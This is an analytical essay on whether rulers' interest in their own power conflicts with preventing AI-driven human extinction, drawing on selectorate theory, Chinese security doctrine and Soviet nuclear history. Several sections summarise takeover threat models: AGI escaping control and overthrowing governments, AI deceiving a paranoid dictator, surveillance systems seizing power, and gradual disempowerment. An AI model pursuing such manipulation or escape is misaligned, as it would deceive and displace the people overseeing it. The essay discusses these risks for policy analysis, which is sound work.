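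People notice disaster relief because it usually comes as direct payments, but a flood barrier may not help anyone until years after the president who funded it has left office. Even then, voters cannot see the damage it prevented. Precautions against AI accidents would presumably have the same political disadvantages.

Some dispute that voters are so shortsighted. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which draws on a 2022 article by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, puts more of the blame on legislators, who typically underestimate public interest in preparedness. This can be reconciled with the election results, because a voter may want good flood defences but not know whether the president has built them, so his preference doesn't affect his vote.

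Healy and Malhotra found that the American government neglects preparedness, and Quiroz Flores and Smith concluded that democratic leaders do more than autocrats to prepare for disasters. Both can be true, because a government can do better than most dictatorships and still spend far too little. A leader who needs many votes has a reason to avoid visibly failing to protect people, but a much weaker reason to pay for protection that nobody will notice.

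### Criticisms of the theory

The evidence for selectorate theory is weaker than its simple logic might suggest. The 2003 book estimated the size of winning coalitions partly from ratings of democracy, so its measure of *W* was closely related to democracy. To show that coalition size mattered in its own right, the book needed to compare countries while holding democracy constant. Instead, it removed from the democracy ratings everything that its measures of *W* and *S* could predict, and controlled only for the remainder.

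Clarke and Stone (2006), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that this procedure attributed to *W* effects that it shared with democracy. When they controlled for democracy, most of the book's important findings disappeared, weakened or changed direction. For example, the book had found that governments with larger coalitions spent more as a share of national income (coefficient 2.32), but the corrected analysis found that they spent less (−4.47).

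The scholars who proposed the theory accepted that their original tests were faulty, but ran new ones that they said still supported it. *A new indicator of coalition size* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith 2022) introduced a better measure of *W* and compared it with eight common indicators of regime type on 30 measures of government policy. The new measure generally did best, even among non-democracies. This answers part of the criticism, though a measure can predict policy well without showing that coalition size causes it.

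China is harder for the theory to explain. Gallagher and Hanson (2013), in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, point out that the book gives China, Vietnam and North Korea identical scores for *W* and *S* for nearly the whole period it covers. All three should therefore have resembled North Korea, with a narrow elite enriching itself and doing little for anyone else. But after 1978 the Chinese government combined repression with rapid growth, large reductions in poverty and more public goods.

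Gallagher and Hanson think selectorate theory neglects people outside the selectorate, who might revolt, and differences in what members of the ruling coalition want. In the 1980s, the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping and his allies promoted provincial officials who gained from economic reform and would therefore support more of it. They did not noticeably enlarge the coalition.

The risk of revolt mattered too. Between 1997 and 2001, state-owned enterprises laid off more than 30 million workers, and many observers expected widespread unrest. Some workers went on strike and demonstrated. In many cases the authorities paid strikers the wages or pensions they were owed but arrested the organisers. The government also expanded welfare payments.

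In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith had already tried to include revolution in their theory. A leader who faces a revolutionary threat in their model may suppress public goods such as freedom of assembly and information, or provide more of them to appease people, depending in part on where his revenue comes from. But Gallagher and Hanson object that the revised model still treats schools, roads and press freedom as a single quantity, so no ruler in it can build more schools while closing newspapers.

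Some safety measures are like roads, which do not help people organise against a ruler, while others are like press freedom, which does. An autocrat may be quite willing to pay engineers to test a dam but much less willing to let journalists report that the inspectors took bribes, even if the reporting would save more lives. Whether he accepts a safety measure may therefore depend less on the size of his coalition than on how that measure works.

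In a later article, *Power Tool or Dull Blade*, Gallagher and Hanson also doubt that the selectorate and the winning coalition mean much where there are no effective rules for replacing a leader. *W/S* is hard to calculate for China because specialists disagree about who belongs to the selectorate, *S*. Susan Shirk emphasised the party's Central Committee, for example, but a critic thought she had neglected retired leaders and the army. The theory is still useful for describing one temptation that all leaders face, but it can't show how far a particular government will give in to it.

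### When the main threat is at home

Writers on security came to study regime survival by questioning older theories, most of which treated states as units that threatened one another. In the "security dilemma", for example, a country arms itself for defence, its neighbour feels threatened and arms too, and both end up less safe. In the early 1990s several scholars argued that this account described Europe and North America better than it described many of the states that had emerged from colonial rule.

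One of them, the political scientist Brian Job, called these states' problem an "insecurity dilemma". *The Insecurity Dilemma* (Job, 1992), a volume he edited, describes state authorities who define national security as the security of their own regime, which brings them into conflict with ethnic, social and religious groups that make incompatible demands. Suppose a government dominated by one ethnic group gives its police more weapons to protect itself against another. Members of the other group feel less safe, some of them take up arms, and the government's fears begin to look justified. The government may call this national security, although no foreign army is involved and much of the nation is in more danger than before.

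*Dependent state formation and Third World militarization* traces the difference to history. Western states faced threats mainly from roughly equal rivals, and their governments had legitimacy at home. Many Third World governments were relatively safe from invasion but insecure among their own people. In *The Third World Security Predicament*, Ayoob (1995) also attributed much of this insecurity to the early stage of state-making in postcolonial countries, which he compared with Western Europe's earlier experience.

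An internal threat can change what a government thinks its weapons are for, an idea Gregory Koblentz has applied to chemical and biological weapons. However, Job and Ayoob were mostly writing about young or weak states. Their explanation does not fit China well, because China has one of the world's strongest states, with a large army and nuclear weapons. Its leaders still worry about many of the same things as the leaders of young or weak states.

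### Political security in China

In April 2014, Xi Jinping presented a "comprehensive national security concept" and launched a party commission to oversee its implementation. The concept originally covered eleven kinds of security, including political, territorial, military, ecological and nuclear security. In *Prepared Testimony before the Senate Armed Services Committee*, Greitens (2021) reports that Xi has called political security the "lifeblood" of national security. She quotes a 2017 article in a party journal that defines political security as protecting Communist Party rule, socialism and the power of a Central Committee with Xi at its centre.

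Sheena Chestnut Greitens, an American political scientist who studies policing in East Asia, concludes that the concept's core goal is to protect the regime. The definition also ties regime survival to the authority of one leader. A party can outlive its leader, as the Chinese Communist Party outlived Mao Zedong, but under this definition a challenge to Xi's position would also be a threat to political security.

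The ranking appears in official texts as well as in Greitens's interpretation. Greitens (2023), *National Security after China's 20th Party Congress*, quotes Xi's October 2022 report to the congress, which describes political security as the "fundamental task" of national security work and international security as a "support". Xi's report also calls the people's security the ultimate goal, which the party's defenders could fairly cite against her reading. Chen Xiangyang, who directs a research centre on the concept at a think tank linked to China's Ministry of State Security, uses a phrase that Greitens translates as "internal as main and external as auxiliary".

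The commission's work seems to match this language. Greitens told the Senate that most of its meetings had dealt with internal matters, such as Xinjiang and the effect of the Covid-19 pandemic on social stability, although many American analysts had expected it to resemble the US National Security Council, which concentrates on foreign policy. Under Xi, spending on domestic security also began to exceed the military budget. Greitens (2021), *China's Approach to National Security under Xi Jinping*, a lecture at Harvard, describes an image that the state news agency Xinhua posted after American and Chinese officials met in Alaska. The image showed a red line that nobody should cross, concerning the party's governing status and the security of the socialist system.

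Xi's view of the Soviet collapse helps explain these priorities. Greitens says Xi appears to blame it on weak ideological commitment, corruption, poor handling of ethnic affairs and too little control over the army and police. These are mostly internal failures, and the Soviet Union collapsed without being invaded, despite having thousands of nuclear warheads. A Chinese leader who drew this lesson could reasonably worry more about officials who no longer believed in the party than about American missiles.

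### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", as in *shipin anquan* (food safety) and *guojia anquan* (national security). In English, "AI safety" usually means preventing AI systems from causing harm by accident or by pursuing unintended goals, while "AI security" suggests protection from hackers, spies or hostile states. A Chinese official can use one phrase, *rengong zhineng anquan*, for both of these and for preventing chatbots from saying things that embarrass the Communist Party.

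Translators therefore have to choose between "AI safety" and "AI security". If they write "AI safety", an American researcher may think the official shares his fear of losing control of the technology. If they write "AI security", the official may seem more concerned with policing. *Guojia* creates a similar problem because it can mean "state" or "nation". Greitens thinks "comprehensive state security concept" would be a good translation of Xi's phrase, since the same Chinese words appear in the name of the Ministry of State Security, which handles political policing.

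But using one word for safety and security doesn't mean a government can't distinguish them. German and Spanish also use one word for both, and German- and Spanish-speaking governments can tell an equipment failure from a political threat. In Chinese, too, the context usually makes the meaning clear. The meaning is unclear mainly in short official statements, which often have very little context.

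### Whether party and nation stand or fall together

The party holds that China's survival depends on party rule, so the two cannot conflict, and it would deny that it puts itself before the nation. Roughly, it argues that foreign governments want a weak China and attack the party because it holds the country together. Jude Blanchette's *Ideological Security as National Security* quotes Xi as saying in 2016 that hostile Western forces had always seen China's growth as a threat to their values and institutions. The quotation appears in Blanchette's introduction to an essay by Tang Aijun, a researcher at the party's academy, who accuses the West of using ideas such as democracy and the rule of law to subvert the party's hold on power.

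The argument that a regime's fall can endanger the nation is a serious one, and Chinese history gives it some support. After the last imperial dynasty fell in 1912, warlords divided the country, Japan invaded it, and civil war continued until the Communists won in 1949. The Soviet Union broke up within months of its Communist Party's fall from power in 1991. A Chinese official could sincerely fear something similar if the Party lost power in China.

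Poland and Hungary survived as states after communist rule ended, and Taiwan and South Korea became democracies without breaking up. China's Communist Party might answer that the Soviet Union is a better comparison because China also has large border regions with distinct peoples. However, about nine in ten Chinese citizens are Han, whereas Russians made up only about half of the Soviet population. Losing Tibet or Xinjiang would be very serious for Beijing, but most of the country could remain one state.

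The record of party rule also counts against the claim. The famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign of forced industrialisation and collective farming, killed tens of millions of people between 1959 and 1961, while the party was firmly in power. Its rule was not enough to keep the people safe, even if they would have been worse off without it.

Similar claims appear in democracies. In 2016 the American writer Michael Anton compared that year's presidential election to United Airlines Flight 93, whose passengers attacked their hijackers on 11 September 2001. He meant that conservatives had to elect Donald Trump or see their country die. Anton may have believed this, but his argument made it easy to confuse a party's defeat with the end of the nation.

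### Sincere belief and self-interest

Private documents can help show what rulers really believe. "Document No. 9", which the party's leadership circulated to officials early in Xi's rule and which later leaked, warned of infiltration by Western values in much the same terms as public speeches. So the fear is not just a show for foreigners. But officials also say things to one another that they may not believe, and those who want promotion have good reason to keep doubts out of an internal memorandum.

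Policies that put economic growth at risk are better evidence that the party means what it says about security, but they don't show its motives. Greitens describes a 2023 crackdown on foreign firms, reportedly led by the Ministry of State Security rather than economic regulators, that risked driving away businesses and slowing growth. A patriot who thought the country would collapse without the party might accept that risk, and so might an official who only wanted to keep his job.

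The two motives lead to different choices only when the rulers' interests visibly differ from the nation's. In 2018, China's legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency, which allowed Xi to stay on. Even if China needs the party, the party may not need any one leader, and someone who thought its rule was essential might worry about what would happen when an ageing leader died without a clear successor. Removing the limit therefore seems to be evidence of concern for the leader's political survival, although Xi may sincerely believe that nobody else can prevent a Soviet-style collapse.

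Rulers reveal more by what they do when they are about to lose power. Many American Federalists believed that Thomas Jefferson would ruin the country, but President John Adams, a Federalist, left office in 1801 after losing to him. He evidently ranked the constitutional order above his own party's rule. The Communist rulers of Poland negotiated partly free elections in 1989 and then let a non-Communist become prime minister. Perhaps they did not really think the nation would die without them, or had run out of money and Soviet support. A government that has never come close to losing power provides no evidence of this kind.

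Leaders who sincerely hold a belief should also respond to evidence about it. If party leaders care most about China's survival, they should at least consider a measure that would make the country much safer but weaken the party's control a little. Leaders who care most about keeping power will reject such a measure, however much safer it makes the country, unless it also protects their own positions. Foreign governments can do little to relieve their fear of losing power. Greitens told the senators that the United States should address China's legitimate interests but could not take on the job of guaranteeing the party's hold on power.

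## Does the risk of extinction make the difference irrelevant?

A ruling party that fears losing power has to fear human extinction too, because it cannot govern the dead. Some people who hope for an agreement on AI conclude that it makes no difference whether Beijing is protecting the party or the people, or whether an American president is thinking of humanity or of the next election. Their reasoning runs roughly as follows:

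1. No regime can outlive the human species.
2. Every regime wants to survive.
3. So every regime has a reason to prevent human extinction.
4. So, where AI could kill everyone, it does not matter whether a government is trying to protect the species, the nation or itself.

This can be called the common-fate argument. Brian Wong, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, states the shared interest behind it in *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (2026). He writes that any account of what AI should be aligned with would condemn a system that threatened the survival of the species. He begins with an April 2026 discussion on Capitol Hill, where Senator Bernie Sanders brought together two Chinese and two American experts to talk about runaway AI. Wong thinks humanity has no choice but to come together against such risks, though he is only "cautiously hopeful"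 that it will. He does not claim that the object of protection is irrelevant, and a person can accept his whole case without taking the argument's fourth step.

That step does not follow from the third, because a government can have a reason to prevent something and a stronger reason not to do what prevention requires. In 1911 a fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist factory in New York killed 146 people, many of them trapped behind a locked stairway door. Factories commonly locked such doors to stop theft. The owners were in the building that day, so they had good reason to fear a fire, but unlike their workers they also worried about theft.

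### The arithmetic of a ruler's risk

A simple formula shows how a ruler might reject a pact that would make him less likely to die. Let *e* be the probability that AI kills everyone within some period, such as ten years. If it does not, the ruler has a probability *f* of losing power in an ordinary way, such as an election, a coup or a revolt. His total risk of losing power is *e* + (1 − *e*) × *f*, where 1 − *e* is the probability that AI does not kill everyone.

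The figures here are invented for illustration. Suppose that without a pact *e* is 5% and *f* is 10%, which gives the ruler a total risk of 14.5%. Other governments offer him a pact that would admit foreign inspectors to his data centres and require him to report accidents publicly. It would lower the risk of extinction to 3%. But he expects his opponents to use the inspectors' findings against him, so *f* would rise to 15% and his total risk to 17.6%. He refuses, although the pact would make everyone safer, including him and his family.

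| | Risk of extinction (*e*) | Risk of losing power otherwise (*f*) | Ruler's total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pact | 5% | 10% | 14.5% |
| Pact with foreign inspectors | 3% | 15% | 17.6% |
| Pact for state control of AI companies | 3% | 6% | 8.8% |

If a pact lowers *e* to 3%, the ruler breaks even when *f* is about 11.9%. He will accept slightly less than two extra percentage points of political risk to cut the risk of extinction by two points.

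The table's last row describes a pact under which both governments would tighten state control of their AI companies. It lowers the risk of extinction by the same amount as the other pact, but it also removes some rich and well-informed people who might have threatened the ruler, so he has an extra reason to sign. A government that cared only about the species would have no preference between the two.

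One objection is that hardly anyone thinks losing office is as bad as dying along with everyone else. If the ruler considers extinction *k* times as bad as losing power, the pact with inspectors is worth signing if *k* is above about 2.5. If *k* is 10, he would let *f* rise from 10% to about 30% for the same reduction in extinction risk.

A president who expects a safe and comfortable retirement presumably puts *k* very high. A dictator who expects his successors to shoot him and imprison his children may put it much closer to 1, unless he cares a good deal about people outside his family. The common-fate argument is therefore strongest for rulers who can safely leave office. Although a party's officials can fear death, the party itself cannot, so the argument also works better for individuals than for parties.

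Wong's proposals would probably affect *f* by different amounts. He wants the two governments to keep a joint list of indicators of dangerous behaviour in AI models and to track AI agents that terrorists or hostile states might release. Neither measure seems likely to weaken a ruler much, and the tracking might strengthen him. Wong also wants more open cooperation between American and Chinese universities. An American president might worry that this would harm the nation by helping Chinese spies. The Chinese Communist Party, which has long warned its officials against infiltration by Western ideas, might worry about its hold on power as well as the nation.

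### Leaders who expect to fall

The ruler with a 10% chance of losing power is fairly secure. Leaders in more trouble may behave differently, and political scientists have studied this mostly in wartime. In their 1994 article *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, George Downs and David Rocke considered a leader whose voters will remove him if a war ends badly. He will lose office if he makes peace now, so he has little to lose personally by fighting on or escalating in the hope of victory, even though most of those killed if the gamble fails will be other people.

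Hein Goemans, in *War and Punishment* (2000), collected data on what happened to leaders who lost wars. Democratic leaders tended to lose office even after a modest defeat, but rarely suffered anything worse. Highly repressive dictators could often survive a modest defeat by suppressing their opponents. The leaders in the greatest personal danger ran intermediate regimes, which excluded much of the population from power but could not fully repress it. They risked exile, prison or death whether they lost narrowly or disastrously, so they had little reason to prefer a narrow defeat. Goemans's best-known example is Germany in the First World War, whose leaders demanded more from a peace settlement as their prospects worsened, because they needed large gains to quieten opposition at home.

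A leader could gamble on AI in the same way. A ruler with an 80% chance of losing power by ordinary means, in a world where *e* is 5%, has a 19% chance of staying in power. A crash AI programme might rescue the economy and help him watch his opponents. If it tripled the risk of extinction to 15% but lowered *f* to 50%, his chance of staying in power would rise to 42.5%. By contrast, a ruler whose *f* was below about 10.5% could not gain from the programme even if it removed every ordinary threat to him, because a 15% risk of extinction would be more than the total risk he already faced.

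The wartime evidence supports this only up to a point. A leader who prolongs a war can often expect to survive it, or at least expect his children to, while a leader who gambles on extinction risks all their lives. The gamble therefore makes most sense for a leader who expects to lose his life anyway, or who does not really believe in the danger. Goemans's findings also suggest that dividing leaders simply into democrats and dictators is a mistake, because a dictator who is secure in power may have less reason to gamble than one who is losing control.

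### Disasters that come late or spare the ruler

A leader with a short time horizon may accept a small yearly risk of extinction from AI, just as leaders have accepted the risk of nuclear war. Wong cites an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, of a 10–20% chance that AI will lead to human extinction within three decades. If the risk were the same every year, it would be only 1.7–3.7% over the next five years. Xi is 73 and Trump is 80, so neither can expect to govern for thirty more years.

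The risk of extinction from AI is unlikely to be the same every year. It presumably depends on what AI systems can do, and much of it may therefore fall in the few years when they first become able to escape control. If a leader thought those years would come during his own term, a short time horizon would make him worry more about AI relative to slower dangers such as climate change. Estimates of when AI will become dangerous therefore matter more to this part of the argument than whether a leader faces elections.

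The common-fate argument also does not cover disasters short of extinction. In a country of 1.4 billion people, a 1% chance that everyone dies and a 10% chance that one person in ten dies each mean 14 million expected deaths. But a ruler would certainly die in an extinction, while in the smaller disaster his private doctors and shelter would probably keep him alive, and his main worry might be unrest afterwards.

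A disease designed with the help of AI could kill a hundred million people and leave every government in office. Quiroz Flores and Smith found that the number of deaths in natural disasters made little difference to leaders with small coalitions, which suggests that some rulers would fear such a disease much less than their subjects would. Rulers may also overrate their shelters. A ruler who wrongly believes he could survive a disaster that would kill everyone will treat the risk of extinction as a danger only to other people.

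Many people do not believe in the danger at all, although Wong describes it as an almost unanimous view that AI agents will threaten the species unless people find ways to prevent it. One dissent, *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, an essay from Perry World House, an institute at the University of Pennsylvania, compares predictions that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will appear in 2027 to religious prophecies of the end of the world. AGI is usually defined as AI that can perform essentially all mental tasks at least as well as people can.

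A ruler who finds this persuasive will set *e* close to zero. If he thinks it is 0.1%, and a pact would cut it to 0.06%, he will refuse the pact if it raises *f* from 10% to more than about 10.04%. In practice, he will refuse any pact that requires him to give anything up. So might a government that cared deeply about the species but agreed with him about the risk. Evidence such as an accident or a convincing test can reduce disbelief, but it probably won't weaken a ruler's attachment to his position.

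### Why an autocrat might be more cautious

AI could remove rulers from power without killing them, a risk the discussion so far leaves out, and there is a good argument that this gives them more to fear from AI than other people have. A system that escaped human control might not kill anyone, but it could hardly leave the government in charge. Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing control of AI, and half of these cases would end in extinction. Someone who cares only about the survival of the species counts a 5% risk, while a ruler who wants to keep power counts the full 10%. In the cases where people survived, the ruler's former subjects might welcome the change if the AI governed well.

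Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, made this argument about China at a technology conference in Lisbon in November 2024. According to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt ‘suicide race’ of AGI*, he said that China's rulers "like their power" and so would have no reason to let a Chinese company build AGI and take that power from them. He thought the American government wanted to keep its power too. Newsio's *China’s AI balancing act* (2024) also reports his view that smarter-than-human AI could weaken the Communist Party's hold on China.

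Tegmark (2024) gave the full reasoning in *The Hopium Wars*, a month before the conference. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but he calls the race to AGI a "suicide race" because he expects companies to learn how to build AGI before anyone learns how to control it. Whichever country finished first would then lose control of its AGI, and the machines would overthrow the American government along with every other human centre of power.

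Tegmark proposes that each country adopt safety standards for its own sake, as countries have done for medicines and aircraft. A company would have to show, with numbers, that its system could be controlled. He points out that regulators already expect a nuclear reactor's risk of meltdown to be below 0.0001% a year. No AGI could pass such a test at present, so companies would sell "tool AI", meaning controllable systems that help with specific goals. Once the United States and China had both adopted standards, they would both want to press every other country to do the same. On this account, nobody has to care about humanity to support the standards, and the rulers who most enjoy power should be the most eager to prevent AGI.

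However, a ruler who would never build AGI in a world without rivals may still build it in this one. Suppose that two governments can either hold back or race. If one of them races, there is a 20% chance that its AI escapes control and ends the power of both rulers. If both race, the chance is 30%, because each cuts corners. If people stay in control, a ruler who raced alone has a 98% chance of keeping power and his rival has only 40%. After a race between the two, each has 60%, and if neither races, each has 90%. These numbers too are only an illustration. They give a ruler the following chances of staying in power:

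| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruler holds back** | 90% | 32% |
| **Ruler races** | 78% | 42% |

If the rival holds back, the ruler should do the same, as Tegmark expects. But if the rival races, holding back does not protect the ruler from the rival's AI, and it leaves him weaker if that AI stays under control. He should then race too, and each ends up with a 42% chance of keeping power when he could have had 90%. Rulers who love power have a strong interest in a pact here, but only if each can be confident the other is keeping it. If the chance of losing control were close to 100%, as Tegmark seems to think it is without a breakthrough, racing would hardly help anyone, though a ruler facing a determined rival might have little left to lose.

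A government's estimate of how likely loss of control is therefore matters a great deal, and many experts do not share Tegmark's estimate. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, includes loss of control among five ways AGI could change the balance of power. Yet CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) also advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, which would make little sense if AGI were sure to overthrow whoever had it.

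Chinese behaviour partly fits Tegmark's prediction. CNAS finds that AGI is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is for Silicon Valley, and might never be, though it is moving up Beijing's list of priorities. Fear of losing control could explain the difference, but so could a shortage of advanced chips or a preference for products that make money sooner. The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026) cites Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, who said that China's rules focus more on information control and data protection, so they do not concentrate on the danger Tegmark describes. California's law, by comparison, requires companies to plan for a system that might exceed human control or cause many deaths. The party's care over what chatbots tell its citizens does not show whether it would also be careful about machines that nobody can switch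 off.

Beijing's caution has also varied with its confidence. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) divides Chinese policy since 2017 into four periods of looser and tighter control. For example, the government regulated lightly until early 2020, then cracked down on technology companies until late 2022. After the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, China again favoured growth and flexible rules so that its companies could catch up. According to the paper, the party generally uses technology for growth when it feels technologically vulnerable and reasserts ideological control when it feels strong.

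If this pattern also holds for dangerous AI, Tegmark's argument works best when China feels secure. A government that thinks it is falling behind has a higher *f*, because it fears both foreign pressure and a weak economy, and it will accept more risk from the technology to lower *f*. American efforts to keep China behind could then make the party less careful, though they might also leave it with less capable systems. The Chinese company DeepSeek restored some of Beijing's confidence with its AI models, but China's economy stayed weak. Carnegie's paper describes this combination as new since 2017 and hard to base predictions on.

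### How an AI might capture a dictator

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari agrees that dictators should be afraid of AI. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about his 2024 book *Nexus*, he observes that no democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor, but generals, governors and relatives assassinated, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. He argues that an autocrat's greatest fear is a subordinate who becomes more powerful than he is, and that AI would be such a subordinate. Harari therefore advises the rulers of Russia and Venezuela not to rush to bring AI into their governments.

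But Harari also thinks that an AI would find it easier to take over a dictatorship than a democracy. In Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he argues that an AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media and large companies. In a highly centralised system, it would need to manipulate only "a single paranoid individual". SuperSummary's study guide *Nexus* quotes his book's description of dictators as "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield".

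Tegmark and Harari mostly answer different questions. Tegmark predicts what a ruler who understood the danger would want, and Harari describes what might happen to a ruler who misjudged it. A dictator can be terrified of AI and still struggle to notice that it is deceiving him, because officials who report failures tend to lose their jobs. Harari thinks a centralised system run by AI would eventually make terrible mistakes and have no way to correct them.

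A dictator who fears his subordinates may also be tempted to use AI to watch his generals. If he has a 5% chance each year of losing power in a coup, and AI surveillance would cut this to 1% but add a 2% chance that the system or its engineers take over, he is more likely to keep power if he installs it. He may install it even if the real odds are much worse, because he has had years to study his generals and knows little about machines.

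The difference between dictatorships and democracies may be smaller than Harari suggests. Roman generals overthrew emperors because soldiers obeyed them, and an AI would also need people or machines to act for it. An experienced dictator often has several security services that spy on one another, partly so that no single adviser can control him. Democracies also concentrate some powers in one person or a small group. The American president alone can order a nuclear strike, and a few executives decide how the leading American companies build and use their AI systems. An AI trying to escape control might be able to deceive a company more easily than it could deceive either kind of government.

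Harari considers it extremely unlikely that a computer will decide to kill everyone. He is more afraid of surveillance empires managed by millions of AIs. His argument still bears on extinction, because a captured or deluded ruler may have nuclear weapons. CleanTechnica (2024), describing his ideas, gives the example of a paranoid dictator who hands a fallible AI the power to launch a nuclear strike. Such a ruler would endanger his people and himself because he feared for his position, without meaning to risk anyone's extinction.

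### Rulers who no longer need their people

A ruler also shares a fate with his people because he needs them to work, pay taxes and serve in his army and police. Nicolae Ceaușescu, the communist dictator of Romania, had about 40,000 secret police agents and 400,000 civilian informers, according to figures Spotmedia quotes from Harari. In December 1989 his army went over to the protesters, and soldiers executed him on Christmas Day. Harari thinks a future Ceaușescu could watch everyone with cameras and AI and would not need the informers. If machines could also do the soldiers' work, he would no longer risk his army changing sides out of sympathy with a crowd.

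Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, develop this idea into a general account of how people could lose their influence without a sudden takeover. As AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, institutions would face less pressure to serve them. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little reason to ensure that its citizens were represented, and it could use AI to shape their beliefs and make it harder for them to organise. Kulveit and colleagues add that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

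Drago and Laine (2025), in *The intelligence curse*, compare the effect to the "resource curse". A government that lives on oil revenue can neglect schools and ordinary workers because its income does not depend on them. Drago's earlier version of the essay, also titled *The Intelligence Curse*, argued that AGI would resemble coal or oil more than the plough or the steam engine, since only very wealthy organisations could develop it and a few of them would control it. In selectorate theory's terms, a ruler with such an income could pay a small coalition well and ignore everyone else.

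Automation would weaken the common-fate argument for every disaster short of extinction. If a government gets nearly all its revenue from people's work, a plague that kills a tenth of the workers costs it roughly a tenth of that revenue. If 90% of its revenue comes from automated companies that keep running, the same plague costs it about 1%. Its ruler would still have good reason to fear extinction, since he would die too, but he would lose a selfish reason to protect millions of other people from smaller catastrophes.

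Oil does not always have this effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when companies found oil there in 1969, and Norwegians have kept their vote and their welfare state. An elected leader needs votes even if he does not need taxes, as long as elections are real. A ruler who no longer needed his people might also treat them quite well if AI made the country so rich that doing so cost him almost nothing. Drago and Laine's argument is therefore more worrying for countries where people already have little say, and for democracies whose leaders are trying to weaken elections and courts.

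*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects to the economic part of Kulveit and colleagues' account. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own capital, and AI could invest it for them. The essay concedes that these owners might be a small fraction of humanity. Their property would also have value only while a government protected it, and a ruler with an automated army might prefer to take it.

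Another objection, from a commenter on LessWrong, is that *The Intelligence Curse* assumes AI will stop improving once it can do every job and will somehow not be dangerous by then. But AI that can do every job can also design weapons. If it kept improving, the ruler might lose control of it soon after he stopped needing his people, and the danger Drago and Laine describe would give way to the one Tegmark describes.

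People might also resist before they lost their influence. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that accounts such as Kulveit and colleagues' include feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it down. These accounts describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although people have often fought over new technology and changed how it was used. Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sharp break in society before the technology arrives.

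Workers who see that AI is about to replace them can still strike and vote, and soldiers still have their weapons. A ruler might therefore be in more danger during the transition than before or after it. He could slow the transition, which would probably make everyone safer. He could also rush to finish it before the opposition organised. He would then resemble a leader who prolongs a losing war, except that his hopes would rest on machines he might not be able to control.

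## What the nuclear age shows about rulers and human survival

The nuclear age offers a partial test of the common-fate argument. From the 1950s, American and Soviet leaders had good reason to think that a war between them could kill them and nearly everyone else, and historians can now read some of what they said about it in private. The test is partial because nobody has fought such a war, and because leaders rarely had to choose openly between their own power and human survival. In 1954, however, a Soviet prime minister said publicly that a new world war would destroy civilization, and his colleagues had to decide how to respond.

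### Malenkov's offence

Georgy Malenkov became head of the Soviet government when Stalin died in March 1953. *MAD, not Marx* (Craig and Radchenko, 2018), a study based partly on Soviet archives, reports that officials had classified an American magazine article on the hydrogen bomb as top secret and sent it to only 23 leaders, Malenkov first among them. He also received reports on a Soviet test in August 1953 that did far more damage than any earlier one. On 12 March 1954 he told a meeting of voters that a third world war would mean the destruction of world civilization. TIME's *The Cold War* pointed out that this was new to Russians, whose leaders had told them for years that a new war would destroy capitalism.

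He retreated to the old doctrine within weeks. On 26 April he told the Supreme Soviet, the country's parliament, that an atomic war would lead to the collapse of the capitalist system. The party's Central Committee still voted on 31 January 1955 to remove him as head of government, and its decree called his March remark "theoretically mistaken and politically harmful". Nikita Khrushchev, the party's first secretary, read the decree to the party's deputies a week later, as Wilson Center's *[Uncorrected] Transcript of a Meeting of the Party group* (1955) records.

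The remark was an offence partly because the party justified its rule by claiming to lead people to the future Marx had predicted, in which capitalism would fall and communism would triumph. If a war could destroy both systems, that triumph was not guaranteed. Khrushchev told the deputies that a war would bring the end of capitalism and "an expansion of our borders". Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, told the Central Committee that communists had no reason to exist except to overthrow capitalism, according to the Wilson Center's *Central Committee Plenum of the CPSU Ninth Session, Morning* (1955).

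Party leaders also worried about morale and authority. The decree warned that such talk could make people passive, which would help enemies who hoped to frighten them with "atomic blackmail". Khrushchev complained that foreign communists had taken the remark for the Central Committee's line. Molotov added that the Italian party leader, Palmiro Togliatti, was still repeating it that January, although Moscow had tried to correct it.

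These reasons all concern the party's doctrine, discipline and influence. Nobody at the meetings seems to have argued that Malenkov had misjudged what the bombs could do, and Khrushchev knew better than most that Malenkov was right. On 1 April 1954, less than three weeks after the speech, Khrushchev had received an article in which Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge of the Soviet bomb, concluded that massive use of nuclear weapons would annihilate the warring states. Khrushchev called him for an explanation, and Kurchatov said the article understated the danger.

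Craig and Radchenko conclude that Khrushchev used the remark against Malenkov in a struggle for power. The decree supports their conclusion, because the remark is only one of many charges, including bad management, failures in agriculture and closeness to Lavrenty Beria, the executed security chief. Khrushchev also accused Malenkov of trying to buy personal popularity.

Within a year the leaders were saying much the same thing among themselves. The Soviet Union tested its first full hydrogen bomb in November 1955, and in January 1956 Kliment Voroshilov, the head of the Supreme Soviet, said that "we'll all die in a few generations". Khrushchev was present and did not contradict him. At the party congress that February, Khrushchev announced that war was no longer inevitable, because the socialist countries had become strong enough to prevent it. This position let the party avoid a nuclear war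 without admitting that socialism could perish in one.

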